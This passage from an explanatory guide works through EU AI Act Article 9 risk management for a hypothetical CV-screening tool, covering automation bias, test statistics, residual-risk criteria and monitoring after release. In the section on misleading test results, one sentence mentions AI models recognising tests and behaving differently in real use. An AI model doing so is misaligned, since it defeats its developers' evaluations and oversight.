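| Estimate | 1.4% per application; about 13% for someone who sends ten; about 1,400 cases a year |
| Range | Roughly 900 to 2,150 cases a year, allowing only for chance in the sampling |
| Basis | Recruiters found 20 wrong rejections in a random sample of 1,000 |
| Differences between groups | About 7% for people who studied abroad and 0.8% for others, based on only ten cases in each group |
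| Severity | Loss of a job chance, and possible ethnic discrimination; the team has not converted either into money |
| Disagreement | Each recruiter's separate count, before discussion |
| Assumptions | Employers follow all the tool's advice, and each application has the same chance of error |
| Reasons to estimate again | A new version of the parser or the scoring model, or customers in a new industry |

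If the company also uses a risk matrix, it can draw each risk as a bar across all the cells its range covers, instead of a dot in one cell. When the bar crosses a boundary between ratings, the reviewer can see that the rating depends on where in the range the true value lies. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several ways of showing uncertainty in such diagrams.

The confidence interval does not cover the possibility that the recruiters who read the sample share the tool's bias against foreign diplomas, in which case the true number of wrong rejections would be higher. The company could have someone who knows those diplomas reread part of the sample, and record both counts.

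## Reducing risks and testing before release

After estimating the hiring tool's risks, the company must reduce them in the order Article 9 sets. Under the European Commission's text, the provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add suitable controls for any risk it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

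This order makes sense because a design change protects applicants at every employer from the day of release. A control protects them only while it works, and a warning helps only if a recruiter reads it and has time to act on it. A provider therefore has little excuse for only warning about a fault it could repair. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so a provider that finds a repair too expensive would have to rely on paragraph 3, which limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce.

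### Three measures against one fault

One risk is that the parser drops part of an applicant's work history. The company could start by making the tool depend less on the parser. After an applicant uploads her CV, the tool would show her the jobs and dates it extracted and prompt her to correct any errors before it calculates a score. This would also protect applicants whose CVs have layouts that no developer has thought of.

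The next measure is a control for errors that applicants overlook. The tool compares the number of words in the document with the number it extracted. If too many are missing, it withholds the score and sends the CV to a recruiter. The instructions then tell employers which layouts the parser handles badly, and recruiters see some misread CVs in training.

Suppose the parser drops text from 2,000 of the 100,000 CVs a year. If applicants correct nine out of ten of these errors, and the word count catches eight out of ten of the rest, the number left is:

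2,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 40

This holds only if the word count catches the errors that applicants missed as often as it catches others. If most of the 200 remaining CVs are photographs, in which the tool cannot count words either, nearly all 200 could get through.

New measures can also cause harm. A correction screen that does not work with screen-reader software would shut out blind applicants, so the company has to add that scenario to its list and assess it like the others.

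Under Article 9, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect deployers to have, and the setting in which they will probably use the system. A large employer may have staff who can interpret error rates for different layouts, but the owner of a small firm who reads applications in the evening probably can't. For such owners, the provider has to rely almost entirely on the first two measures.

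### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

The tool's broadest control is the recruiter who reads each rejected application. This works only if she notices when the tool is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, and researchers' estimates of it vary widely.

Some measured rates of following incorrect AI advice are low. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

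In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled the experts, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

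Radiologists rated mammograms far less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A product that is wrong less often might produce different results.

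Part of the gap may be because the tumour experts had already made their own estimate before they saw the wrong advice, while the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A recruiter reviewing the tool's rejections is more like the radiologists, since she knows the tool's verdict from the start and has usually agreed with it.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people had judged a case correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept to their own judgment 80% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. The 80% therefore reflects a general reluctance to change their minds as well as skill at spotting the AI's errors.

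The company estimates that the hiring tool causes 1,400 wrong rejections a year if employers always follow its advice. If recruiters corrected 80% of them, 280 would remain, compared with about 1,120 if they corrected only 19.8%, the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists were right. Neither number is a forecast, because none of these studies involved screening job applicants.

### Reviewers in hiring experiments

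Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another group. Without AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. Their choices closely matched the AI's when its advice was moderately biased, and they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe. The advice sometimes swayed even participants who thought it was poor.

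Because the candidates were equally good, following the advice never meant choosing a weaker one, and it is unclear whether participants would have gone against it to choose a clearly stronger applicant. The experiment does show that people can read every application and still act on the bias in the advice, because that bias can't be seen in any single application.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants. One group received no AI advice, another received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that used both.

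When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The group without AI somewhat favoured women, while the group with the discriminatory model favoured men. The European Commission, whose researchers ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025).

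### Making human review more effective

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. The provider designs the interface, so it can try to reduce the bias through that design as well as by asking recruiters to check carefully.

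It could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own view. This matters most for difficult cases, such as the misread CVs the tool sends to a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right, but did not significantly raise it on the items the model had got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A recruiter who receives a misread CV should therefore not see a provisional score.

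Berger and colleagues propose a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In a simulation using the judgments in their datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. However, it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The second person overruled a wrong AI only 47% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

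A company that worries mainly about wrongful rejections might instead interview every applicant favoured by either the recruiter or the tool. Both procedures require someone to read every application without the tool's help, which would take up most of the time employers hoped to save. An employer could use them on only a random sample of applications, but the other applicants would then go without this protection.

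Training comes last in the legal order, and the evidence for it is weak. In Wilson and colleagues' study, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, like those used in workplace bias training, before choosing candidates. They selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Whatever the company chooses, it should measure whether reviewers catch errors. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks on human oversight, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. All seven concern organisational arrangements and none tests whether reviewers catch errors, so a tool could pass them all even if no recruiter ever overturned a rejection.

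To find out how often recruiters correct the tool's wrongful rejections, the company could write 200 applications from invented but plainly qualified people, set the tool to reject them, and mix them into the queues of recruiters who have agreed to take part. If the recruiters overturn 120 of these rejections, the review catches about 60% of such mistakes. The company can then use that figure in its risk estimates instead of assuming that review always works.

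### Testing against limits set in advance

Article 9 requires providers to test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is what the company measures, such as the share of CVs from which the parser drops text. A probabilistic threshold can combine a limit with a level of confidence, such as 95% confidence that the parser drops text from fewer than 1 in 1,000 CVs.

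The plan should also set the number of tests in advance, or the company could repeat them until the parser passes. A parser that fails on 1 in 1,000 CVs will process 3,000 CVs without a failure about 5% of the time. If the company ran 14 such tests on different CVs and reported only the best, it would have about a 51% chance of reporting no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the parser fails on a share p of all CVs, and the company tests n CVs that are independent of one another. The probability that one CV causes no failure is 1 − p, so the probability of no failures in n tests is:

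(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is an upper bound on the parser's failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the company cannot rule out any rate below that bound with 95% confidence.

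| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The test in the last row would need three times as many CVs as the tool receives in a year. Testing on this scale is impractical for harms that would be grave even if they happened once, such as publishing applicants' health data. For those harms, the company needs other evidence, ideally a design in which the tool never stores the data.

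If one CV fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the company needs roughly 4,700 tests to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. It should decide beforehand how many failures it will allow, because otherwise it will be tempted to extend the test whenever a CV fails.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

The classic example of this problem comes from driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would need to drive this far without a death:

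3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were about the same as human drivers', measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far, and around 96 people would die in that time. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

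Their calculation treats the miles driven as the only evidence. In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, argued that this is unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without many other precautions. The contributor preferred to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Strong claims remain hard to prove with this approach too, because confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it.

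Suppose, for example, that the hiring tool's parser either never fails or fails on 1 in 1,000 CVs. If a careful inspection of the design has left only a 10% chance that the fault exists, 3,000 tests without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If the chance was 50% before testing, the same tests reduce it to about 5%.

### When the bound is misleading

The rule of three applies to real applications only if the test CVs resemble them. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made the same point about driverless cars, which would have to face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers they were compared with. If the hiring tool's company collects test CVs from its own staff, it will get few scanned documents or foreign diplomas, and it will have no CVs for scenarios that nobody has listed.

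Generating test CVs with a language model can introduce a different error. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models consistently prefer CVs they wrote themselves, even when the quality is the same. This bias ranged from 67% to 82% when the alternative was a human-written CV. If a hiring tool uses the same model that wrote its test CVs, it could score qualified applicants well in testing and poorly in real use.

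A test can also mislead if an AI model recognises it and behaves differently in real use. Developers may find this harder to notice because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), testing before release shows signs that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A representative sample can also miss failures that affect a small group. If 1% of applicants write their CVs with screen-reader software, a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of their CVs. The upper bound on the failure rate for this group is 3/30, or 10%. The tool could therefore fail on 100 of the group's 1,000 applications a year and still stay within the overall limit of 1 in 1,000. To support that limit for the group, the company would need about 3,000 CVs from the group, which may be impossible to find.

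The tests must also be independent. Suppose the company makes 3,000 CVs from 30 layouts by changing the names and jobs. If the layout alone determines whether the parser fails, the company has only run 30 different tests, 100 times each, and the upper bound is 10% again.

Testers may not notice every failure either. They can easily check whether the parser has kept every job on a CV, but deciding whether a score is too low takes some judgment. If they overlook half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

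Any change to the tool after the test, including a repair or an update to the supplier's language model, weakens the result. If the company finds a failure, fixes the parser and runs the same 3,000 CVs again, a clean result shows only that the repair works on those CVs. Because the developers have now adapted the parser to them, the company needs CVs that the developers have not seen to support a new upper bound.

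### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 9 allows providers to test in real-world conditions, under rules in Article 60. In these tests, real applicants supply the CVs, and the tool has to work with an employer's own software. This reduces the mismatch between tests and use and can expose failures nobody thought to test for.

A cautious company could begin with a silent trial, in which the hiring tool scores real applications but nobody at the employer sees the scores. Recruiters decide as before, so no applicant loses an interview because of a bad score. The company then examines the applicants whom the recruiters invited and the tool would have rejected. Someone has to reread these applications, because the recruiters will sometimes have been wrong.

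A silent trial cannot show how recruiters respond to the scores. In a second stage, recruiters would see the scores, and the company would record how many applications they open, how long they spend on each and how many rejections they overturn. Before the employer turns anyone down, a second reader could protect applicants by checking every rejected application without seeing its score. This reader's decisions would also give recruiters feedback, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they lacked.

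Even a successful trial leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. If the parser never fails in a three-month trial of 5,000 applications, it could still fail 60 times a year by the rule of three. Recruiters who know they are in a trial may also read more carefully than usual, and the habit of confirming rejections without reading the applications may take longer than three months to form.

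The company can learn more from a short trial by running it at an employer where it expects problems, such as one with many applicants who trained abroad. It would probably find more failures there, but the failure rate would not be typical of its other customers.

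## Deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even after design changes, controls and tests, the hiring tool will wrongly reject some applicants. The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires the company to reach an acceptable level of residual risk both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and a tool can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

### Twelve hazards within the limit

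Suppose the company has listed twelve hazards, and each still causes 5 serious wrongful rejections a year. It counts a wrongful rejection as serious if the applicant was clearly qualified and out of work. Its limit is 10 a year per hazard, so every hazard passes. Together, however, they cause:

12 × 5 = 60

The limit per hazard would allow a total of up to 120. Unless the company also sets a limit for the whole tool, nobody will have decided whether 60 or 120 is acceptable. If it set that limit at 30, the tool would fail even though every hazard is within its own limit.

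A limit on the total would not be enough by itself. If one hazard caused 25 serious rejections and the others almost none, the total would stay below 30, but all 25 applicants might be blind people whose CVs the parser cannot read.

The company also has to check whether the hazards depend on the same safeguard, because adding up twelve separate estimates would not reveal this. The figure of 5 might be based on recruiters correcting three out of four errors. If recruiters stop reading rejections, each of the twelve hazards causes 20 serious rejections a year, and the total rises to 240.

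The plan must also state which number the company will compare with the limit. If the company found 5 serious cases in one year's applications, the true yearly average could be as high as 11.7 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is over the limit of 10. If it found 10 cases in two years, the upper end would be about 9.2 a year, which would be within the limit. Comparing the upper end with the limit gives the company a reason to collect more data.

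Developers of the most advanced AI models often don't judge whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they tend to decide on risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, and criteria for the combined risk are often absent or only implied.

### Tests of acceptability

The company still has to justify its limits of 10 and 30. Safety law and engineering offer several tests, which can give different answers for the same tool.

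The test "as far as possible" requires a provider to reduce a risk as much as it can, whatever the cost. Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), it may stop when the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. An ordinary cost–benefit test lets it stop sooner, once the next measure's cost is higher than its benefit.

Suppose the company could take three further measures, with each reading taking 15 minutes at €40 an hour:

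| Measure | Cost per year | Serious rejections prevented | Cost per rejection prevented | Serious rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the application of any rejected applicant who asks (2,000 a year) | €20,000 | 20 | €1,000 | 40 |
| Give the 15,000 rejected applications closest to the cut-off a second reading | €150,000 | 10 | €15,000 | 30 |
| Give the other 55,000 rejected applications a second reading | €550,000 | 5 | €110,000 | 25 |

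Suppose also that a serious wrongful rejection costs the applicant €8,000 in wages on average, and that the company considers it grossly disproportionate to spend more than three times that amount, €24,000, to prevent one. A cost–benefit test would then require only the rereading on request. ALARP would also require a second reading near the cut-off, which brings the total down to the limit of 30. Reducing risk "as far as possible" would require all three measures, then a third reader, a fourth and so on. The €8,000 covers only wages, so this calculation cannot show whether discrimination is acceptable.

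Another test is whether the tool is any worse than present practice. Suppose recruiters working without it would make 90 serious wrongful rejections in 100,000 applications. The tool would make 60 even before the company took any of the three measures, so it would pass. The comparison is easy to explain, but the test is easier to pass for a provider whose customers already hire badly. It also gives the company no reason to spend €20,000 on preventing 20 serious rejections.

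The last test weighs benefits against risks. The company cannot count the time employers would save by not reading weak applications, because its own conditions of use require a recruiter to read every application that the hiring tool advises rejecting. It could count faster replies, and fewer wrongful rejections if it has evidence of them. The tool may also be unfair to applicants, who bear the risk while the employer gets most of the benefit. A patient who accepts the risk of a medical device, by contrast, usually hopes to benefit from it.

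The company can use ALARP to decide when it may stop adding measures, but not whether the resulting tool is good enough to sell. A tool could still do too much harm after the company has taken every practicable measure. To decide whether to sell it, the company needs its overall limit, the comparison with present practice and an honest account of the benefits.

### The case against "as far as possible"

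The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* that this was unworkable and that lawmakers should adopt a standard of reasonableness.

Part of their evidence comes from medical devices. EU law also requires device makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but it defines this as reducing them without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission copied much of the wording into its AI proposal but left out the definition. The Commission had also interpreted the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to the device standard ISO 14971 because the standard treated "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Later guidance excluded economic considerations.

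Manufacturers continued to consider costs. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, though Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" means little more than current good practice in the industry. The rule looked very strict, but it let companies follow industry custom in deciding when to stop reducing risk, and encouraged them to hide how they had decided.

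They expected the same to happen with AI, where a developer can always add one more safeguard. Their alternative draws on the law of negligence, in which courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars almost useless.

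Reasonableness can also lead to a stricter result. If a system remains dangerous after its provider has done everything possible, and its benefits are small, the provider should not release it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge the objections to their view that a strict rule signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness, while a flexible one encourages companies to settle every doubt in favour of lower costs. They answer that risks should weigh more than costs. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, and some practitioners say this margin should widen as the risk grows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore suggested ALARP as a possible compromise for the AI Act.

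Their account shows convincingly that "as far as possible" caused confusion, but it does not show whether patients were less safe under the strict reading. The case for ALARP therefore rests more on honesty and consistency than on evidence of fewer injuries.

### The wording lawmakers adopted

The final text contains parts of several drafts:

| Question | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act |
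|---|---|---|---|
| How far must design reduce risks? | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| What must the judgment be? | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Does the article mention weighing measures against the system's benefits? | No | Yes | No |

Lawmakers dropped "as far as possible" from Article 9, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had hoped, but they didn't adopt Parliament's explicit standard of reasonableness for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. They also removed a sentence from the proposal that required providers to tell users about residual risks. Another article of the Act still requires providers to give deployers certain information.

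Legal scholars disagree about what "acceptable" remaining risk means. Some think the word allows an ordinary cost–benefit test, since supporting innovation is one of the Act's aims. Others think a provider cannot use a system's benefits to justify its risks, because the Act focuses mainly on preventing harm and seldom mentions benefits.

*Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a framework that combines precaution with proportionality. It sorts AI systems into the three zones that engineers use with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Banned uses are intolerable, and minimal-risk uses are broadly acceptable. High-risk systems are in between, and society should tolerate them only if the provider has reduced their risks until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

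In this framework, three legal terms determine how much a provider must do. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" widens the range of risks the provider must address. "Appropriate" measures are those that suit the severity and uncertainty of the risk. The "state of the art" is what competent developers can currently achieve, so the acceptable level of risk falls as methods improve. If parsers that can reliably read two-column CVs become common, the hiring tool's company can no longer accept errors it accepted a year earlier.

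The framework gives providers a usable point at which to stop reducing risk and a reason to revisit old decisions. Its legal basis is less certain, because Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which still appears in the Act's rule on systems that keep learning after release, as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that reading for medical devices in 2010. A company that follows ALARP does more than a cost–benefit test would require, but a court that took "technically feasible" literally could still demand more.

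### A numerical limit for automated vehicles

None of these tests gives a number that applies to every provider. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, do suggest a target for manufacturers of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

The Commission based this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. It is therefore a version of the present-practice test, which an automated vehicle passes if it is about as safe as comparable transport with human drivers. The figure is only indicative, so a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

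Setting a risk limit is easier than showing that a vehicle meets it. To support a limit of one death per 10 million hours with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of operation without a death, according to the rule of three. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would take about 34 years to reach that total.

The draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, contains no comparable figure, because it requires objective criteria but lets each provider set the acceptable level. Two companies selling similar hiring tools could therefore both follow the standard even if one allowed 30 serious wrongful rejections a year and the other 300. The standard has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall risk, and its contents list includes an annex on the evidence that should support these criteria.

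There are good reasons for the standard not to set a single level of acceptable risk. It has to cover border control and credit scoring as well as hiring, and no single unit of harm fits them all. Regulators could instead set a separate limit for each use, but some uses lack the data for one. Vehicle regulators could concentrate on deaths, which authorities have counted for decades. A similar baseline for hiring would require someone to reread a large sample of applications that recruiters had rejected without AI. Regulators could begin collecting such data now, but until they set limits, each provider will have to defend its own.

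### Accepting risks that other people bear

A wrongly rejected applicant did not agree to the risk and may never learn of it. Critics can reasonably ask what entitles a company that profits from the tool to accept the risk on her behalf.

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on autonomous robots, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that the size of a residual risk is not enough to decide whether it is acceptable. In their view, it also matters which people are exposed to the risk, whose decision it is to accept it, and which people can obtain protection or redress. They add that people sometimes put up with a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives, which does not make its risks ethically acceptable. This applies closely to job applicants, who can rarely choose how an employer screens them.

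Someone has to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider knows the system best, which justifies letting it do the analysis but not letting it choose the limits alone. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators with political legitimacy to guide these decisions, and affected groups to have real influence over them. They doubt that standards bodies can fill this role, because industry insiders dominate those bodies and civil society groups often lack the money and status to take part. In a letter to the Commission about a complaint, the European Ombudsman noted that the bodies writing the AI standards must address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

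For the hiring tool, the company could ask trade unions and applicants' organisations to comment on the limit of 30 before it sees any test results. It should publish the limit and answer their objections in writing. Rereading applications on request would also give applicants some redress. These steps make it harder for the company to decide in its own favour, but applicants still can't veto the decision.

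### Rights that allow no trade-off

Some critics object more fundamentally that benefits to others cannot offset a violation of one person's rights. If the tool rejects a woman because of her ethnic origin, faster replies to a thousand other applicants do not make the rejection acceptable.

The objection is right about deliberate or known violations. EU law generally forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions, so the company cannot plan to tolerate a certain number of such cases. But accepting a small probability of a violation is different from accepting the violation itself. Human recruiters sometimes discriminate too, and a rule requiring zero risk would forbid every method of hiring. The company may therefore release a tool with some remaining risk of discrimination, as long as it has worked to prevent discrimination, keeps checking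 for it and corrects what it finds. Once the company knows that the tool marks down a particular ethnic group, it can no longer call this a remaining risk.

The law is less strict when a neutral rule happens to disadvantage a group. An employer can sometimes justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Scoring CVs lower for unusual layouts would almost certainly fail this test, because the company can repair the parser. Requiring fluent English might pass for a job that involves writing to English-speaking customers.

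Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act balances rights against purposes. It bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion may be just as great. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* would have assessors strike a similar balance for each application by estimating the size of the risk and then weighing the application's benefits against its detriments. But elected lawmakers wrote the Act's exceptions, and a software company has no such mandate, so it should treat the legal limits as fixed and weigh benefits against detriments only within them.

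The draft standard seems to take a similar approach. Its annex on fundamental rights covers the scope, strength and character of each right and the extent of the interference with it. For the hiring tool, the company could first ask a lawyer whether a pattern of rejections is lawful, and apply its numerical limits only if it is.

### Average improvement and concentrated harm

A tool can reduce the total amount of harm and still leave one group worse off. Suppose the company rereads applications on request and adds a second reading near the cut-off, so that 30 serious wrongful rejections remain. It then looks at applicants who trained abroad:

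| Applications | Serious wrongful rejections by recruiters alone | Serious wrongful rejections with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from people who trained abroad | 15 | 20 |
| 90,000 from everyone else | 75 | 10 |
| All 100,000 | 90 | 30 |

The tool cuts the total by two thirds, so it easily passes the comparison with present practice. But among people who trained abroad, the number of serious rejections rises by a third. Their rate is 2 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for everyone else.

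The company can meet this objection by adding a rule that no group may do worse than under present practice. The rule protects only the groups that the company has thought to examine, and with numbers this small, the difference between 15 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The company should collect more data and, until it has them, treat the doubt as a reason for caution. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the tool is fair.

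A provider might reply that blocking the tool would hurt the 65 other applicants it protects each year. That is a serious argument if the provider can only release the tool as it is or keep it off the market, but usually the provider can also change it. For instance, it could stop scoring applications with foreign diplomas and send them straight to recruiters, who would assess them about as well as before.

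### Who signs, and what the record should show

Article 9 does not specify who makes the judgment, so the company has to choose someone. The choice matters for its directors as well as for applicants. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that although the Act does not regulate boards directly, it creates expectations of oversight, traceability and advance risk assessment. In their view, this calls into question courts' reasons for deferring to directors' decisions.

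At the hiring tool's company, the risk manager could sign a statement that the evidence meets the criteria, and the managing director could sign the decision to accept the overall risk. Neither person's bonus should depend on the release date. Separate signatures show whether a later failure came from bad evidence or a bad decision.

Punzi and colleagues ask providers of recruitment software how they define acceptable residual risk, and why they consider the risk from each hazard and from the whole system acceptable. A record for the hiring tool could answer as follows:

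| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limits | 10 serious wrongful rejections a year per hazard and 30 overall; no group worse off than under present practice; approved before the first test |
| Result | Every hazard passes; the overall estimate is 30; people who trained abroad may be worse off |
| Uncertainty | The range for each estimate, and what would happen if recruiters stopped reading rejections |
| Measures not taken | A second reading of the other 55,000 rejected applications, at €110,000 per serious rejection prevented |
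| Consultation | What applicants' organisations said about the limits, and how the company replied |
| Disagreement | Objections from staff, with names if they agree |
| Decision | No release until the company has dealt with the result for people who trained abroad |

Such a record also helps courts and authorities judge the decision fairly. After a scandal, people easily believe that the company should have seen it coming. Some legal scholars therefore suggest that courts should treat these decisions as they often treat business decisions, and ask whether managers acted in good faith and on sufficient information instead of judging by the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because these decisions put other people's livelihoods at risk, while business decisions mostly risk shareholders' money. A thorough record should count in the company's favour, but it should not excuse a limit that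 was indefensible from the start.

### When the risk remains too high

A provider may put a high-risk AI system on the market only if the overall residual risk is acceptable, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), guidance from the German electrical engineering association VDE. The provider describes the remaining risk in the instructions for use.

If a system fails the provider's own test, the provider can add a risk-reduction measure, restrict what the system does or give up the product. New evidence can justify raising the limit, for instance if a better study shows that the original baseline was wrong, but the failure alone cannot. A provider that raises the limit should record the old limit, the new one and the reason, and ask the people it consulted to comment again.

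Limiting the system helps only if the limit holds in practice. The company should make the tool produce no score for people who trained abroad, rather than tell employers in the manual not to use those scores. This creates a new hazard, because recruiters might leave the unscored applications until the interview slots are full. The company would have to assess that scenario and repeat both judgments before releasing the tool.

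## Reviewing the plan after release

Before release, the company's estimates for the hiring tool depend on test CVs, small samples and guesses about how recruiters will behave. Once employers use the tool, the company can check these estimates against real applications. Article 9 of the European Commission's text requires "regular systematic review and updating" of the risk management system. The draft standard *AI Risk Management* divides the work after release into collecting information, reviewing it and taking action.

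### One fault, from data to report

The company first collects data. It counts how often the parser drops text, rereads a random sample of rejected applications each month, and records how often recruiters overturn the tool's advice.

The company then compares the results with the assumptions in the risk management file. For example, it may have assumed that the parser drops text from 2,000 of the 100,000 CVs a year, but the count for March corresponds to 5,000 a year. The company could not make this comparison if the file contained only "parser errors: low".

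Next, the company reassesses the risk. It discovers that job centres have started handing out a CV template that the parser reads badly. If applicants still correct nine out of ten errors and the word count still catches eight out of ten of the rest, the number of misread CVs that receive a score rises from 40 a year to:

5,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 100

Many of the new cases come from people who are out of work, so more of them could end in serious wrongful rejections. The number of these rejections may now exceed the hazard's limit of 10 a year.

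The company repairs the parser and tests it on CVs the developers have not seen. Until the repair is ready, the company sends every CV in the new template to a recruiter. It also decides whether it has to report the fault to an authority, and enters the new figures in the file.

### The duty to monitor

The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the legal requirements. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

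Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's text of *Recital 155* includes other devices and software in this analysis. For the hiring tool, this would cover personnel software that hides applicants with low scores.

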